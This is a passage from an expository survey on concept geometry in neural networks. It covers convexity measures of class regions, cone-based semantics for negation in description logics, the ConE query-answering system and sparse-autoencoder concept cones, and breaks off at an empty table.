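His objections show that concepts built around prototypes don't have to be convex. They may still be convex in people or in networks, but finding out requires measurement.

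### "And", "or" and "not"

Convexity also determines which combinations of concepts count as concepts. Let A be the square where both coordinates run from 0 to 2, and B the square where both run from 1 to 3.

- "A and B" is the square where both coordinates run from 1 to 2. A segment between two shared points lies inside both sets, which is why intersections stay convex.
- "A or B" contains (0, 2) and (1, 3) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 2.5).
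- "Not A" contains (−1, 1) and (3, 1) but not their midpoint, (1, 1).

Some ordinary concepts are not convex because they join alternatives with "or". Hernández-Conde observes that apples can be red or green but not the orange that lies between the two in colour space. Swans are white or black but never grey, so their colours form two disconnected pieces, which together are not even star-shaped.

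One solution, which Tětková and colleagues mention in their summary of Gärdenfors' ideas, is to require only basic concepts to be convex and let compound ones consist of several convex regions. Another is to replace the union with the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both regions. The hull includes grey swans, and using it breaks the distributive law. If "black" runs from 0 to 1 on a brightness scale, "grey" from 4 to 6 and "white" from 9 to 10, the hull of black and white runs from 0 to 10. "Grey and (black or white)" is then the whole grey interval, but "(grey and black) or (grey and white)" is empty.

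Negation is more restrictive. If a set and its complement are both convex, a hyperplane separates them, so each is a half-space apart from points on the boundary. Convex concepts with a true "not" must therefore be half-spaces, but the intersection of two half-spaces is generally not a half-space. For example, the half-planes x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 intersect in a quadrant whose complement isn't convex, because it contains (−1, 2) and (2, −1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Once two attributes have different directions, a system in which every concept is convex has to give up either the true "and" or the true "not", and the logic of cones gives up the true "not".

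Subsumption causes no such trouble. A large disc for "animal" can contain separate discs for "dog" and "cat", which half-spaces could not do.

Correlations between properties may also make a concept non-convex. Gärdenfors discusses the idea that "mountain" is roughly a triangle in the plane of width and height, because a low and very wide rise doesn't count as a mountain. Hernández-Conde notes that the edge of the triangle need not be straight. Suppose a rise 1 km wide has to be at least 1 km high, one 2 km wide at least 1.8 km, and one 3 km wide at least 2 km. Then rises with a width and height of (1, 1) and (3, 2) are mountains, but their midpoint, (2, 1.5), is too low to be one.

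Treating membership as a matter of degree gives the same pattern. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, let an object z belong to a concept to a degree C(z) between 0 and 1. In place of convexity they require

C(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p · C(z′)^(1−p)

for all z, z′ and p from 0 to 1, a condition known as log-concavity. If every degree is 0 or 1, this is ordinary convexity.

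The bell curve C(x) = exp(−x²/2) meets the condition. Its values at 0 and 2 are 1 and 0.14, so its value at the midpoint must be at least √(1 × 0.14) = 0.37, and it is 0.61. Multiplying two functions that meet the condition gives a graded "and" that also meets it. The obvious graded "not", 1 − C, fails the condition because its value is 0.86 at both −2 and 2 but 0 halfway between them.

Tull and colleagues trained a network that stores each concept as a bell curve. They used pictures of simple shapes labelled with their colour, size, shape and position, and the network learned concepts that matched the colour spectrum. The designers had built convexity into this network, so the result does not show whether ordinary networks develop it without this design.

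### Two measures of convexity

Tětková and colleagues tested this on five networks pretrained on unlabelled data, both before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a labelled task. They defined the region of a class as the inputs that the network assigns to that class. A pretrained network has no classes yet, so they trained a linear readout on its last layer, with all other weights frozen, and used the readout's predictions to label the inputs at every layer.

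The Euclidean measure of convexity starts with two inputs that the network assigns to the same class. It places ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between their activations at the chosen layer and runs each point through the remaining layers. The pair's score is the share of these points that the network assigns to the same class. If eight of the ten stay in the class, the pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

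The graph measure uses paths through the data instead of straight lines. Each activation at the layer is a node linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and the length of each link is the Euclidean distance. The score for two nodes of the same class is the share of intermediate nodes on the shortest path between them that also belong to that class. A pair scores 1 if the nodes are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them. Using 3, 5 or 20 neighbours made little difference.

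A region can have a high graph score and a low Euclidean score. Suppose the activations of one class form a horseshoe around another class. Short steps along the horseshoe stay inside the first class, which raises its graph score, but a straight line between the two ends crosses the other class, which lowers its Euclidean score.

For the opposite case, suppose one class has two tight clusters, at (−5, 1) and (5, 1), and a second class fills the line from (−5, −1) to (5, −1). If the network separates the classes at x₂ = 0, the segment between the two clusters stays in the first class's region. But no data points lie along that segment, so the shortest path in the graph either runs through the second class or doesn't exist.

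At the last layer, every class scores 100% on the Euclidean measure, whatever the network has learned. The labels come from a linear readout of that layer, so each class is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. The measure is informative only at earlier layers, where it tests whether the remaining layers assign every point on a straight segment to the same class. If the inputs were labelled by their true classes instead, a score of 100% would be guaranteed only if the network made no mistakes.

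### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table lists the five tests. "Frozen" means the pretrained network with only a new readout. The last column shows the graph score after shuffling the labels, which is roughly one divided by the number of classes.

| Domain | Network and data | Classes | Accuracy, frozen / fine-tuned (%) | Shuffled-label graph score, frozen / fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
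| Images | data2vec, ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 46.8 / 83.6 | 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Human activity | convolutional network, wrist motion sensors | 4 | 72.2 / 77.0 | 25.05 / 25.07 |
| Audio | wav2vec 2.0, spoken digits | 10 | 64 / 99.9 | 9.15 / 8.51 |
| Text | RoBERTa, newsgroup posts | 20 | 60 / 69 | 5.13 / 5.12 |
| Medical images | I-JEPA, blood cells | 8 | 85.3 / 93.5 | 12.74 / 12.09 |

Convexity was well above the shuffled baseline in every domain, and fine-tuning generally increased it. The scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data, so they are not comparable between domains.

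The change from layer to layer varied:

- In the human activity network, the frozen model's Euclidean score rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to 100% at the last. The fine-tuned model started higher. Graph scores also rose but stayed lower, and neither model reached 100%.
- In the audio network, both scores generally rose through the layers, and the Euclidean one was usually higher.
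- In the frozen text network, the graph score stayed almost level, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half.
- In the blood cell network, both scores rose fastest in the early layers. The graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

Tětková and colleagues suggest that graph scores were below 100% because some regions consist of disconnected parts. Among newsgroup posts, closely related topics are also near each other, so a shortest path can pass through a neighbouring topic.

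The shuffled baseline is easy to beat, because any label that similar inputs tend to share would pass. Beating it shows only that labels are related to position. The baseline also applies only to the graph measure. For the Euclidean measure, comparing the trained network with an untrained one would help separate the effects of learning from those of architecture.

Each region also contains the inputs that the network assigns to a category, correctly or not. The frozen image model misclassified more than half of the test photographs, so the convexity of regions such as "cat" is a property of the network's own categories, which may differ considerably from human ones.

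### Convexity and later accuracy

If convexity helps learning, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to recognise afterwards. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity in the pretrained model with its recall after fine-tuning (the share of its examples that the model recognised). The correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity. The two convexity scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other.

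The correlation of 0.24, which the researchers describe as strong, is statistically clear but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. ImageNet supplies 1,000 of the 1,042 classes across the five domains, so the result probably reflects the image model more than the other four. Distinctive appearance is also a simpler explanation than convexity, since any decent network will group very distinctive classes tightly before fine-tuning and recognise them well afterwards.

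The work later appeared in *Nature Communications*. In the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), the researchers say that convexity may emerge naturally as machines learn and could indicate how well a model will learn a task. If convexity proves a reliable predictor, designers might train networks to form convex regions on purpose, which could help most when examples are scarce.

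So far there is little evidence that making regions more convex brings such benefits. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers with more convex regions also agreed better with human behaviour in tests. But increasing convexity through fine-tuning had an inconsistent effect on this agreement.

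### Concepts in several pieces

All these measurements concern classes that a readout separates. Attributes such as "striped" are a harder case, because "striped" can fail the convexity test even when tigers and zebras each pass it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar based their concept activation regions on a smoothness assumption: if two activations are close together in a densely populated part of the space, both should have the concept or both should lack it. To decide which, they compare how densely examples and counterexamples surround a point h. The concept density is

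ρ(h) = average of κ(h, e) over the examples e − average of κ(h, e′) over the counterexamples e′,

where the kernel κ is a function that shrinks with distance. The concept's region is where ρ is positive. In practice they fit a support vector classifier, which approximates this rule without having to consult every example.

For the four animals of the first section, take κ(h, e) = exp(−|h − e|²). The density of "striped" is 0.48 at the tigers' position, (1, 1), and −0.48 at the lions' position, (1, −1). It is exactly 0 at (0, 0), where the linear classifier led to a contradiction, and 0.0002 at (3, 3), far from all four animals. Unlike the score of a half-space classifier, the density approaches 0 far from the examples.

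The regions outperformed linear classifiers most clearly in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the number of dimensions. They used 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept, and a hyperplane could separate the two sets more easily in the early layers, which had more dimensions. Linear accuracy often dropped in the deeper layers, which had fewer dimensions.

Flat boundaries are enough for some concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using the records of 171,942 men. Regions with flat boundaries identified the five standard grades of the disease with 90–100% accuracy. The grade was not among the network's inputs, but the task was fairly easy because the inputs included the two scores doctors use to calculate it.

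Because these regions can have any shape, "and", "or" and "not" are intersection, union and complement, and all the laws of ordinary logic hold. But the regions support far fewer inferences. We can infer nothing from two striped examples about the activations between them. The smoothness assumption lets a learner extend the concept only to close neighbours, so the learner needs examples from every cluster.

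Mikriukov and colleagues criticise concept activation regions for still having a sharp boundary between a concept and everything else, since no such boundary exists where a network mixes up cars and trucks. They instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the concept vectors of individual images, so that one concept can have several peaks and two concepts can overlap. Each bell curve is log-concave and would count as a graded concept in Tull and colleagues' sense, but a mixture with separate peaks would not. The method needs a separate vector for each image because a linear classifier trained on even 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-groups.

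Such a mixture resembles the earlier proposal to let compound concepts consist of several convex regions. That proposal needs a limit on the number of regions, because any set of 200 activations is a union of 200 single points, and a single point is convex. A small number of convex regions would be evidence about a network only if they covered new examples of the concept and excluded new counterexamples.

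## Cones and negation

Convex sets in general have an "and" but no true "not", and restricting them to half-spaces adds a true "not" but loses the "and". Cones allow both operations if "not" means something weaker than "everything outside". *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation* (Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter, 2020) proposed using cones this way to represent ontologies. Earlier models that represented concepts as convex regions could express that no cat is a dog, but not that every animal is a vertebrate or an invertebrate, because convex regions have no true "or".

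### The polar cone

In this proposal, the negation of a cone X is its polar cone,

X° = {v : v·w ≤ 0 for every w in X}.

If the inner product measures similarity, the polar cone X° contains the vectors that are not similar to any member of X, meaning those at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every member. X° is always convex, because if v·w and v′·w are both zero or negative for every w in X, so is (v + v′)·w.

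Let A be the right half-plane, x₁ ≥ 0. If v is in the polar cone of A, then v·w ≤ 0 for every w in A. The vectors w = (0, 1) and w = (0, −1) together give v₂ = 0, and w = (1, 0) gives v₁ ≤ 0. "Not A" is therefore the negative half of the horizontal axis. The polar cone of that half-axis is the right half-plane again, so "not not A" is A.

Negating a closed convex cone (one that includes its boundary) twice gives back the same cone. This follows from Farkas' lemma, which says that if a vector w lies outside such a cone X, some vector z in the polar cone X° has a positive inner product with w. Because w is then similar to something in "not X", it cannot belong to "not not X". For example, the wedge between (1, 0) and (1, 1) does not contain w = (1, 2). The vector z = (−1, 1) has inner products of −1 and 0 with the two edges of the wedge, so it belongs to the polar cone, and z·w = 1. In *Embedding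 Ontologies in the Description Logic ALC by Axis-Aligned Cones*, Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter (2023) also use the lemma to defend this kind of negation, on the grounds that a vector is outside a concept exactly when it is similar to something in the concept's negation.

"And" is the intersection of two cones. "Or" follows from "and" and "not" by De Morgan's law, which equates "A or B" with "not (not A and not B)", or (A° ∩ B°)° in symbols. For example, the polar cones of the rays through (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the left and lower half-planes. These intersect in the third quadrant, whose polar cone is the first quadrant. "Or" therefore gives the conic hull of the two rays, which includes everything between them.

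Every closed convex cone contains the origin, so the origin alone represents the empty concept. "A and not A" always equals the origin alone, because any vector v in both cones must satisfy v·v ≤ 0, which holds only for v = 0.

*Conceptual Orthospaces* (Leemhuis, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for choosing cones. It requires concepts to be convex in the ordinary Euclidean sense and negation to be based on dissimilarity. Leemhuis proves that, under some further restrictions, only convex cones and a slightly looser family of shapes meet both requirements.

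### Neither A nor not A

For the right half-plane A, "A or not A" is the whole plane, because every vector is the sum of a vector in A and a vector in its polar cone, "not A". But the point (−1, 1) is in neither cone. It is not in A because its first coordinate is negative, and it is not in "not A" because its second coordinate is not zero.

Özçep and colleagues interpret such points as cases of incomplete knowledge. A medical record may show that a patient has a disease, show that the patient does not have it, or contain no information either way. Leemhuis points out that negation as set complement merges the last two cases, whereas the polar cone distinguishes them. *Learning with cone-based geometric models and orthologics* (Leemhuis, Özçep and Wolter, 2022) gives the example of a classifier whose training data contain no evidence about whether an animal can swim. The classifier should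 then assign neither "can swim" nor "cannot swim".

The status of an "or" statement cannot be worked out from the status of its parts, so "undetermined" does not behave like a third truth value. Let B be the first quadrant, whose negation is the third quadrant. The point (−1, 1) is undetermined for A, for "not A" and for B. It belongs to "A or not A", but it is undetermined for "A or B", which is just A because B lies inside A. Özçep and colleagues accept this consequence, since someone can know that a disjunction is true without knowing which half is.

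The undetermined region is large. In the plane, a wedge with an opening angle of α degrees, where α is at most 180, has a polar cone with an opening angle of 180 − α degrees. Together they always cover half the plane, leaving the other half undetermined.

### The logic of arbitrary cones

The distributive law does not hold for general cones. Let P, Q and S be the rays at 45, 90 and 135 degrees, through (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). "P or S" is the wedge between the outer rays, and it contains Q because (0, 1) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1). So "Q and (P or S)" is Q. But Q meets each of the other rays only at the origin, so "(Q and P) or (Q and S)" is the empty concept. The law failed in the grey swan example for the same reason, because the hull of two concepts included the points between them.

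A more familiar inference also fails. If a thing is an animal, and it is either not an animal or a dog, it should follow that it is a dog. Let "animal" be the first quadrant and "dog" the ray at 45 degrees inside it. "Not animal" is then the third quadrant. Together with the dog ray, it generates the whole plane, so "not an animal, or a dog" is true of everything. The second premise therefore adds no information, and we can conclude only that the thing is an animal.

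In *Orthologics for Cones*, Leemhuis and colleagues worked out which laws remain. Closed convex cones obey minimal orthologic, a system with three main rules for negation:

- "Not not A" is A.
- If every A is a B, then everything that is not B is not A.
- Anything follows from "A and not A".

De Morgan's laws follow from these. The failed inference about the dog is an instance of the orthomodular law. That law holds in quantum logic, where concepts are linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin, so the logic of cones is weaker than quantum logic.

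Cones do obey a restricted version of the orthomodular law. Suppose B lies inside A, and a cone C contains "not A or B". If "B or not C" equals "(A and C) or not C", then "A and (not A or B)" equals B. In the example, the only cone that contains "not animal or dog" is the whole plane. Its negation is the origin, so the rule would apply only if "dog" equaled "animal", which it does not. The restricted law does not follow from minimal orthologic, so it is a further fact about cones. But Leemhuis and colleagues note that some structures obey it and still have no representation by cones, so their list of laws was incomplete.

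### Axis-aligned cones

Ontologies normally use classical logic, which includes the distributive law. Özçep and colleagues proved that a system of cones obeys this law if and only if any two of its cones either share more than the origin or lie at least 90 degrees apart. The rays at 45 and 90 degrees share only the origin and are 45 degrees apart, so a system containing both violates the law.

Axis-aligned cones meet the condition. Each is a product of one factor per coordinate, and each factor is the whole line (written ± below), the non-negative half-line (+), the non-positive half-line (−), or zero alone (0). There are therefore 4ⁿ such cones in n dimensions.

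Negation works on each coordinate separately, swapping + with − and ± with 0. If a cone allows any value in its first coordinate (±), its members can have arbitrarily large positive or negative values there. A vector in the negation must have an inner product of at most zero with all of them, so its first coordinate must be 0.

The table shows the flying and hunting animals from formal concept analysis, arranged in the plane.

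| Concept | Factors | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | (−, +) | Upper left quadrant |
| Hunts | (+, +) | Upper right quadrant |
| Does not fly | (+, −) | Lower right quadrant |
| Flies or hunts | (±, +) | Upper half-plane |
| Flies and hunts (eagles) | (0, +) | Upper half of the vertical axis |
| Flies, does not hunt (doves) | (−, 0) | Left half of the horizontal axis |
| Hunts, does not fly (wolves) | (+, 0) | Right half of the horizontal axis |
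| Neither | (0, −) | Lower half of the vertical axis |

Each of the four complete descriptions occupies one half-axis. The point (1, 1) stands for an animal that hunts and may or may not fly.

Classical logic returns because an axis-aligned cone is fully determined by the half-axes it contains. "And" keeps the half-axes that both cones contain, "or" keeps those that at least one contains, and "not" keeps those the cone does not contain. These are set operations on a finite set, so every classical law holds. The dog inference works again if "dog" is the upper half of the vertical axis and "animal" is still the first quadrant. "Not animal, or dog" is then the left half-plane, which meets the first quadrant only in "dog".

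One drawback of this repair is that concepts that exclude each other must lie at least 90 degrees apart, so no dog could have a positive cosine similarity with any cat, however alike they look.

The other drawback is the number of dimensions required. Attributes can't each have their own coordinate. If "red" were the right half-plane and "square" the upper half-plane, "not red" would be the left half of the horizontal axis, which lies inside "square", so everything that isn't red would be square. Keeping k attributes independent requires a separate half-axis for each of their 2ᵏ combinations. A space of 512 dimensions has 1,024 half-axes, enough for only ten independent attributes. The additive arrangement that Uselis and colleagues studied can fit ten such attributes into ten dimensions.

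Other systems of cones also obey the distributive law, but Özçep and colleagues argue that an axis-aligned model of the same dimension can replace any of them, so they don't reduce the number of dimensions needed. Leemhuis and colleagues turned to arbitrary cones partly because these can work in fewer dimensions, although the logic they support is weaker.

### Cone models of ontologies

Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies. Such an ontology contains general statements ("every dog is an animal") and facts about individuals ("Rex is a dog"). The description logic ALC builds concepts using "and", "or", "not" and two quantifiers over relations, as in "has a child who is a doctor" and "has only doctors as children".

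The main theorem of Özçep and colleagues is that an ALC ontology has a model made of axis-aligned cones if and only if it is satisfiable, meaning that some ordinary interpretation makes all its statements true. In such a model, every individual is a point other than the origin, every concept is an axis-aligned cone, and "every A is a B" means that A's cone lies inside B's.

Without quantifiers, the proof that turns an ordinary interpretation into cones follows the table. Each complete description that the ontology allows, such as "flies and hunts", gets its own half-axis. A concept's cone is the hull of the half-axes for the descriptions that fall under it. If the ontology says that every dog is an animal, the description "dog but not animal" is not allowed, so the cone for "dog" lies inside the one for "animal". Each individual then goes inside the cones that the facts about it require.

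In the opposite direction, from a cone model to an ordinary interpretation, the proof must fill in facts that the cone model may leave undetermined. It assigns each individual one complete description compatible with its position. The animal at (1, 1) hunts, but its position leaves open whether it flies, so it can be described as either an eagle or a wolf.

The theorem shows that every consistent ontology, even one about nonsense categories, has a cone model. Like Xiong's proof that his formal concepts form a lattice, the theorem gives no evidence that trained networks contain such a model.

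### Faithful models

A model can satisfy an ontology and still imply facts we don't know. Suppose we know only that an animal flies or hunts. We have to place it somewhere in the upper half-plane, but every point there lies in the "flies" quadrant, the "hunts" quadrant or both. Wherever we place it, the model specifies whether it flies, hunts or does both, which we don't know.

A strongly faithful model avoids this by placing an individual in a concept only if the ontology entails that the individual belongs there. Weak faithfulness requires only that the membership not contradict the ontology. Özçep and colleagues achieve strong faithfulness by writing every coordinate's factor twice. "Flies" becomes (−, −, +, +), "hunts" becomes (+, +, +, +), and "flies or hunts" becomes (±, ±, +, +). The point (1, −1, 1, 1) now belongs to "flies or hunts" but to neither "flies" nor "hunts".

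They also prove that the model can still be strongly faithful without half-lines if each complete description gets a whole axis. Every concept is then a linear subspace whose factors are all ± or 0. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer cones to subspaces for statements without quantifiers.

*Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a method that can produce a faithful model and one that guarantees every model it produces is faithful. The doubling construction shows that a faithful model can be produced, but training a cone model with an ordinary loss function could still produce one that places individuals in concepts without justification.

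### Quantifiers

Özçep and colleagues represent a relation such as "has parent" with a matrix of zeros and ones that has a row and a column for each half-axis. A one means that the relation can lead from one half-axis to another. "Has a male parent" is the hull of all half-axes from which "has parent" leads to something male. "Has only male parents" means "does not have a parent who is not male", so it can be expressed using the negation already defined.

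Suppose "male" is the first quadrant and "female" is the third, each the negation of the other. If the matrix leads from every half-axis to both a male half-axis and a female half-axis, then "has a male parent" and "has a female parent" each cover the whole plane. Robin, whose sex is unknown, can be placed at (1, −1). The model still implies that Robin has a father and a mother, even though neither parent appears in the facts.

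An older method, TransE, represents a relation as a fixed step from one point to another, so all of a person's parents belong at the same point. In an example from Özçep and colleagues, Alice's parents, Bob and Charlotte, end up side by side, so Bob's parent Robin wrongly becomes Charlotte's parent too. The cone model avoids this error, but its matrix records only which kinds of people can be related, not that Bob in particular is Alice's father.

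Nested quantifiers make the proof much harder. Suppose Narcissus is vain and loves himself. Then he loves someone vain, loves someone who loves someone vain, and so on without end. Each step gives a narrower description of him, so no finite description is complete. The method that assigns one half-axis to each complete description therefore cannot start.

The 2020 version avoided the problem by limiting how deeply quantifiers could be nested. The later version allows infinitely long descriptions and sorts them by how many steps along a relation they need. It puts new descriptions on new axes, so the model can grow without moving anything already placed. The full theorem may therefore need infinitely many dimensions, and even a model of limited depth can grow exponentially. An activation space has a fixed number of dimensions, so at most the depth-limited version could apply to it.

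### How much room negation has

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues recommended looking for cones in trained vision models. Leemhuis and colleagues, who developed the cone logic, were less hopeful about finding logical structure that training had not built in. They argue that a learning algorithm has to impose suitable shapes during training if its results are to support logical reasoning. They built cones into two algorithms that assign several labels to each example, one using classical logic and the other a weaker orthologic, and called the results promising.

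Their main argument is that a linear classifier accepts a half-space, and the intersection of two half-spaces is generally not a half-space. One linear classifier therefore cannot represent every combination of concepts. The argument leaves open whether the activations in trained networks are arranged in a way that represents these combinations.

Polar negation would be a demanding condition. Suppose "dog" covers all vectors within 30 degrees of a direction d. A vector outside this cone, at an angle θ to d, is θ − 30 degrees from the nearest dog vector. To count as "not dog", it must be at least 90 degrees from every dog vector, so θ must be at least 120 degrees. "Not dog" therefore consists of the vectors within 60 degrees of −d.

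In the plane, the concept takes up one sixth of all directions and its negation one third. In three dimensions, the shares are 7% and 25%. In 512 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine with d of around 0.04 in size, but a vector is in "not dog" only if its cosine is −0.5 or less. The probability that a random vector lands there is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, and the probability that it lands in "dog" is even smaller, so practically every random vector is undetermined.

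Activations are not random, and training could in principle push everything that isn't a dog to the opposite side, but it cannot do this for three or more concepts at once. Two cones of this width lie in each other's negations only if their central directions are at least 150 degrees apart, and no three directions can all be that far apart, in any number of dimensions. The squared length of the sum of k unit vectors is k + k(k − 1)c, where c is the average cosine between them. Since this cannot be negative, c is at least −1/(k − 1). For three vectors that is −0.5, so at least one pair is no more than 120 degrees apart.

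Narrowing the cones only slowly increases the number of concepts that can exclude one another. With a radius of 1 degree, the limit is 29. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes to exclude one another, the radius would have to be below 0.03 degrees.

These limits apply to round cones, which have some width in every direction. Flatter cones have larger negations. If three perpendicular feature directions generate a cone, its polar cone contains one eighth of all vectors, however many dimensions the space has. But the concept is then confined to a three-dimensional subspace, so an activation with any noise outside that subspace is not strictly a member. A test on a real network would have to allow some tolerance, and its result would depend on how much.

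The result would also depend on where the origin is. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After this step no two activations have a negative inner product, so no picture can be more than 90 degrees from a dog, and none can fall in the negation of the 30-degree cone. Subtracting the average activation changes the angles and may allow negative inner products. Anyone claiming that a network uses polar negation therefore has to specify the origin, and also the inner product, because whitening changes angles too.

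### ConE and the true complement

*ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also uses cones, but for negation it replaces the polar cone with the complement. It answers questions over knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. One example asks for the directors of non-American films that won an Academy Award. The database may lack some of the links needed for the answer, so the system has to predict them.

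ConE represents a set of answers as a product of sectors, each in its own plane. A sector has a central direction and an opening angle between 0 and 360 degrees, with 0 for an individual entity. To negate a sector, ConE rotates the central direction by 180 degrees and subtracts the opening angle from 360. The negation of a 60-degree sector is thus the remaining 300 degrees, whereas its polar cone would cover only 120. Within one plane, every direction is in A or "not A", so this geometry cannot represent incomplete knowledge.

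The 300-degree sector is not convex, so a single sector cannot always represent "and" exactly. Two such sectors facing opposite ways, for example, overlap in two separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose one sector as an approximation. On 8,000 random pairs, the area shared by the learned and true intersections averaged 61% of their combined area. For "or", ConE keeps a list of the separate cones.

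The complement that Zhang and colleagues describe as exact is exact only in a single plane, and their best model used 800. Suppose a concept is the product of two sectors, and an entity falls inside the first and outside the second. The entity is not in the concept, because it is outside the second sector, and it is not in the negation, because that requires being outside both. With 800 sectors, an entity must be outside every one to belong to the negation, so some entities are again in neither the concept nor its negation. In practice, ConE ranks entities by their distance from the cone, so it can still give useful answers for these entities.

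The table compares ConE with BetaE, an earlier system that represents sets of answers as probability distributions. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks in percent, so a correct answer counts 100 if ranked first, 50 if ranked second, and 10 if ranked tenth.

| Knowledge graph | Without negation, ConE / BetaE | With negation, ConE / BetaE |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 49.8 / 41.6 | 14.8 / 11.8 |
| FB15k-237 | 23.4 / 20.9 | 5.9 / 5.4 |
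| NELL995 | 27.2 / 24.6 | 6.4 / 5.9 |

ConE did better throughout, but both systems scored far lower on questions with negation than on those without. The two groups of questions also differ in structure, so negation may not explain the whole drop. ConE's advantage on questions without negation suggests that much of its success came from the sectors and the learned operations rather than its treatment of "not".

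On FB15k, questions with more correct answers also tended to have wider cones, although the model was not trained to match the opening angle to the number of answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 depending on the type of question. When two conditions had no answer in common, the learned intersection was usually narrower than when they shared several answers, but it did not shrink to nothing as a true intersection would.

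## Feature dictionaries, clusters and curved manifolds

Logicians designed the cones of the previous section to support negation. Cones also appear in research on trained networks because one of the field's main tools, the sparse autoencoder, describes each activation by adding features and never subtracting them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger, finished network. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of weights z, and its decoder uses these weights to add up learned feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

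z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training reduces the squared distance between x and its copy x̂, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the weights at zero. Training needs no labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The list of feature directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions. For the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues learned 32,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space and used about eight for each image patch. The copies explained over 88% of the variation in the activations.

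Because ReLU never returns a negative number, the copies lie in the conic hull of the feature directions once the constant c is subtracted. For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), this is the wedge from the first section. Limiting the number of active features removes part of this cone. If only one of the two weights can be nonzero, only the edges of the wedge remain, and they do not form a convex set.

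If the weights must also sum to 1, the weighted sums fill a bounded convex hull instead. For the same two vectors, this is the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The vectors now act as example points, and no mixture of them can lie outside the segment. The point (1, 0.7), for instance, is 30% (1, 0) and 70% (1, 1).

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas. It required each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so the directions lie in the convex hull of the data. It let the weights in z have any sum, so the reconstructions can fill the data's conic hull.

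They did this to make the results repeatable. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder several times on the same DINOv2 activations and matched the features across runs as closely as possible, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54. A slightly relaxed version of their design reached 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction accuracy. Two ordinary runs can produce quite different cones for the same network, so the cone from a single run is weak evidence about the network's own geometry.

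### Two meanings of "concept cone"

"Concept cone" can mean the set of all weighted sums of some feature directions, where the weights are non-negative. It can also mean the set of all activations whose inner product with each of those directions is at least zero.

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) generate the wedge from 0 to 45 degrees. An activation satisfies (1, 0) if its angle is between −90 and 90 degrees, and (1, 1) if its angle is between −45 and 135 degrees. It therefore satisfies both between −45 and 90 degrees, a wedge three times as wide as the first. The point (1, −1) lies on the edge of this wider wedge, but an autoencoder with these two features can't reconstruct it exactly, because it equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), which requires a negative coefficient.

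The satisfied cone is the dual cone of the generated cone, which is the polar cone reflected through the origin. The dual of the dual is the original cone, so each cone determines the other. Adding a direction either widens the generated cone and narrows the satisfied one, or leaves both unchanged. For example, if (0, 1) is added to the two directions above, the generated cone grows and the satisfied cone shrinks until both are the first quadrant.

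The two cones support different inferences. The satisfied cone represents "and", as in Xiong's lattice hypothesis, because each new attribute is another condition to meet. The generated cone instead contains every mixture of the given features. Reading it as "has all these attributes" gets subsumption backwards, because adding an attribute should make a concept more specific but makes this cone larger.

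In an autoencoder, the encoder tests which half-spaces an activation falls in, and the decoder generates a cone. Research published in 2025 found that a cone of several dimensions, rather than a single direction, underlies language models' refusal of harmful requests.

### Do labels and autoencoders select the same cone?

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compared autoencoders with concept bottleneck models in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. A bottleneck model scores an image for concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's markings, and then classifies the image from those scores alone. Each concept has a direction in activation space and a score between 0 and 1. Rocchi and colleagues argue that because neither method uses negative weights, both select a generated cone, the bottleneck model by using labels and the autoencoder by reconstructing activations.

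The parallel is loose because a bottleneck model uses its directions to detect concepts and never rebuilds an activation from them. The region where a concept's condition is met is therefore a more natural description of the model's behaviour. Its scores also range only from 0 to 1, and sums of directions with weights in that range fill a bounded shape, which is a parallelogram for two directions.

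Whether the autoencoder's cone contains the bottleneck's directions is still a question that can be tested. For each bottleneck direction v, Rocchi and colleagues looked for the non-negative weights that best rebuild v from the autoencoder's directions, with a penalty that favours using few of them. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. Three other measures compare the two methods more directly:

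- R² measures how well a linear map predicts the bottleneck's scores from the autoencoder's weights.
- F1 measures the overlap between the 20 most active concepts of each method on the same image.
- Alignment averages two correlations between each autoencoder feature and its best match in the bottleneck model, one for their directions and one for their activity across images.

The table compares trained autoencoders with untrained, random ones. Each cell gives the trained score, then the random one. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

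| Network and images | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
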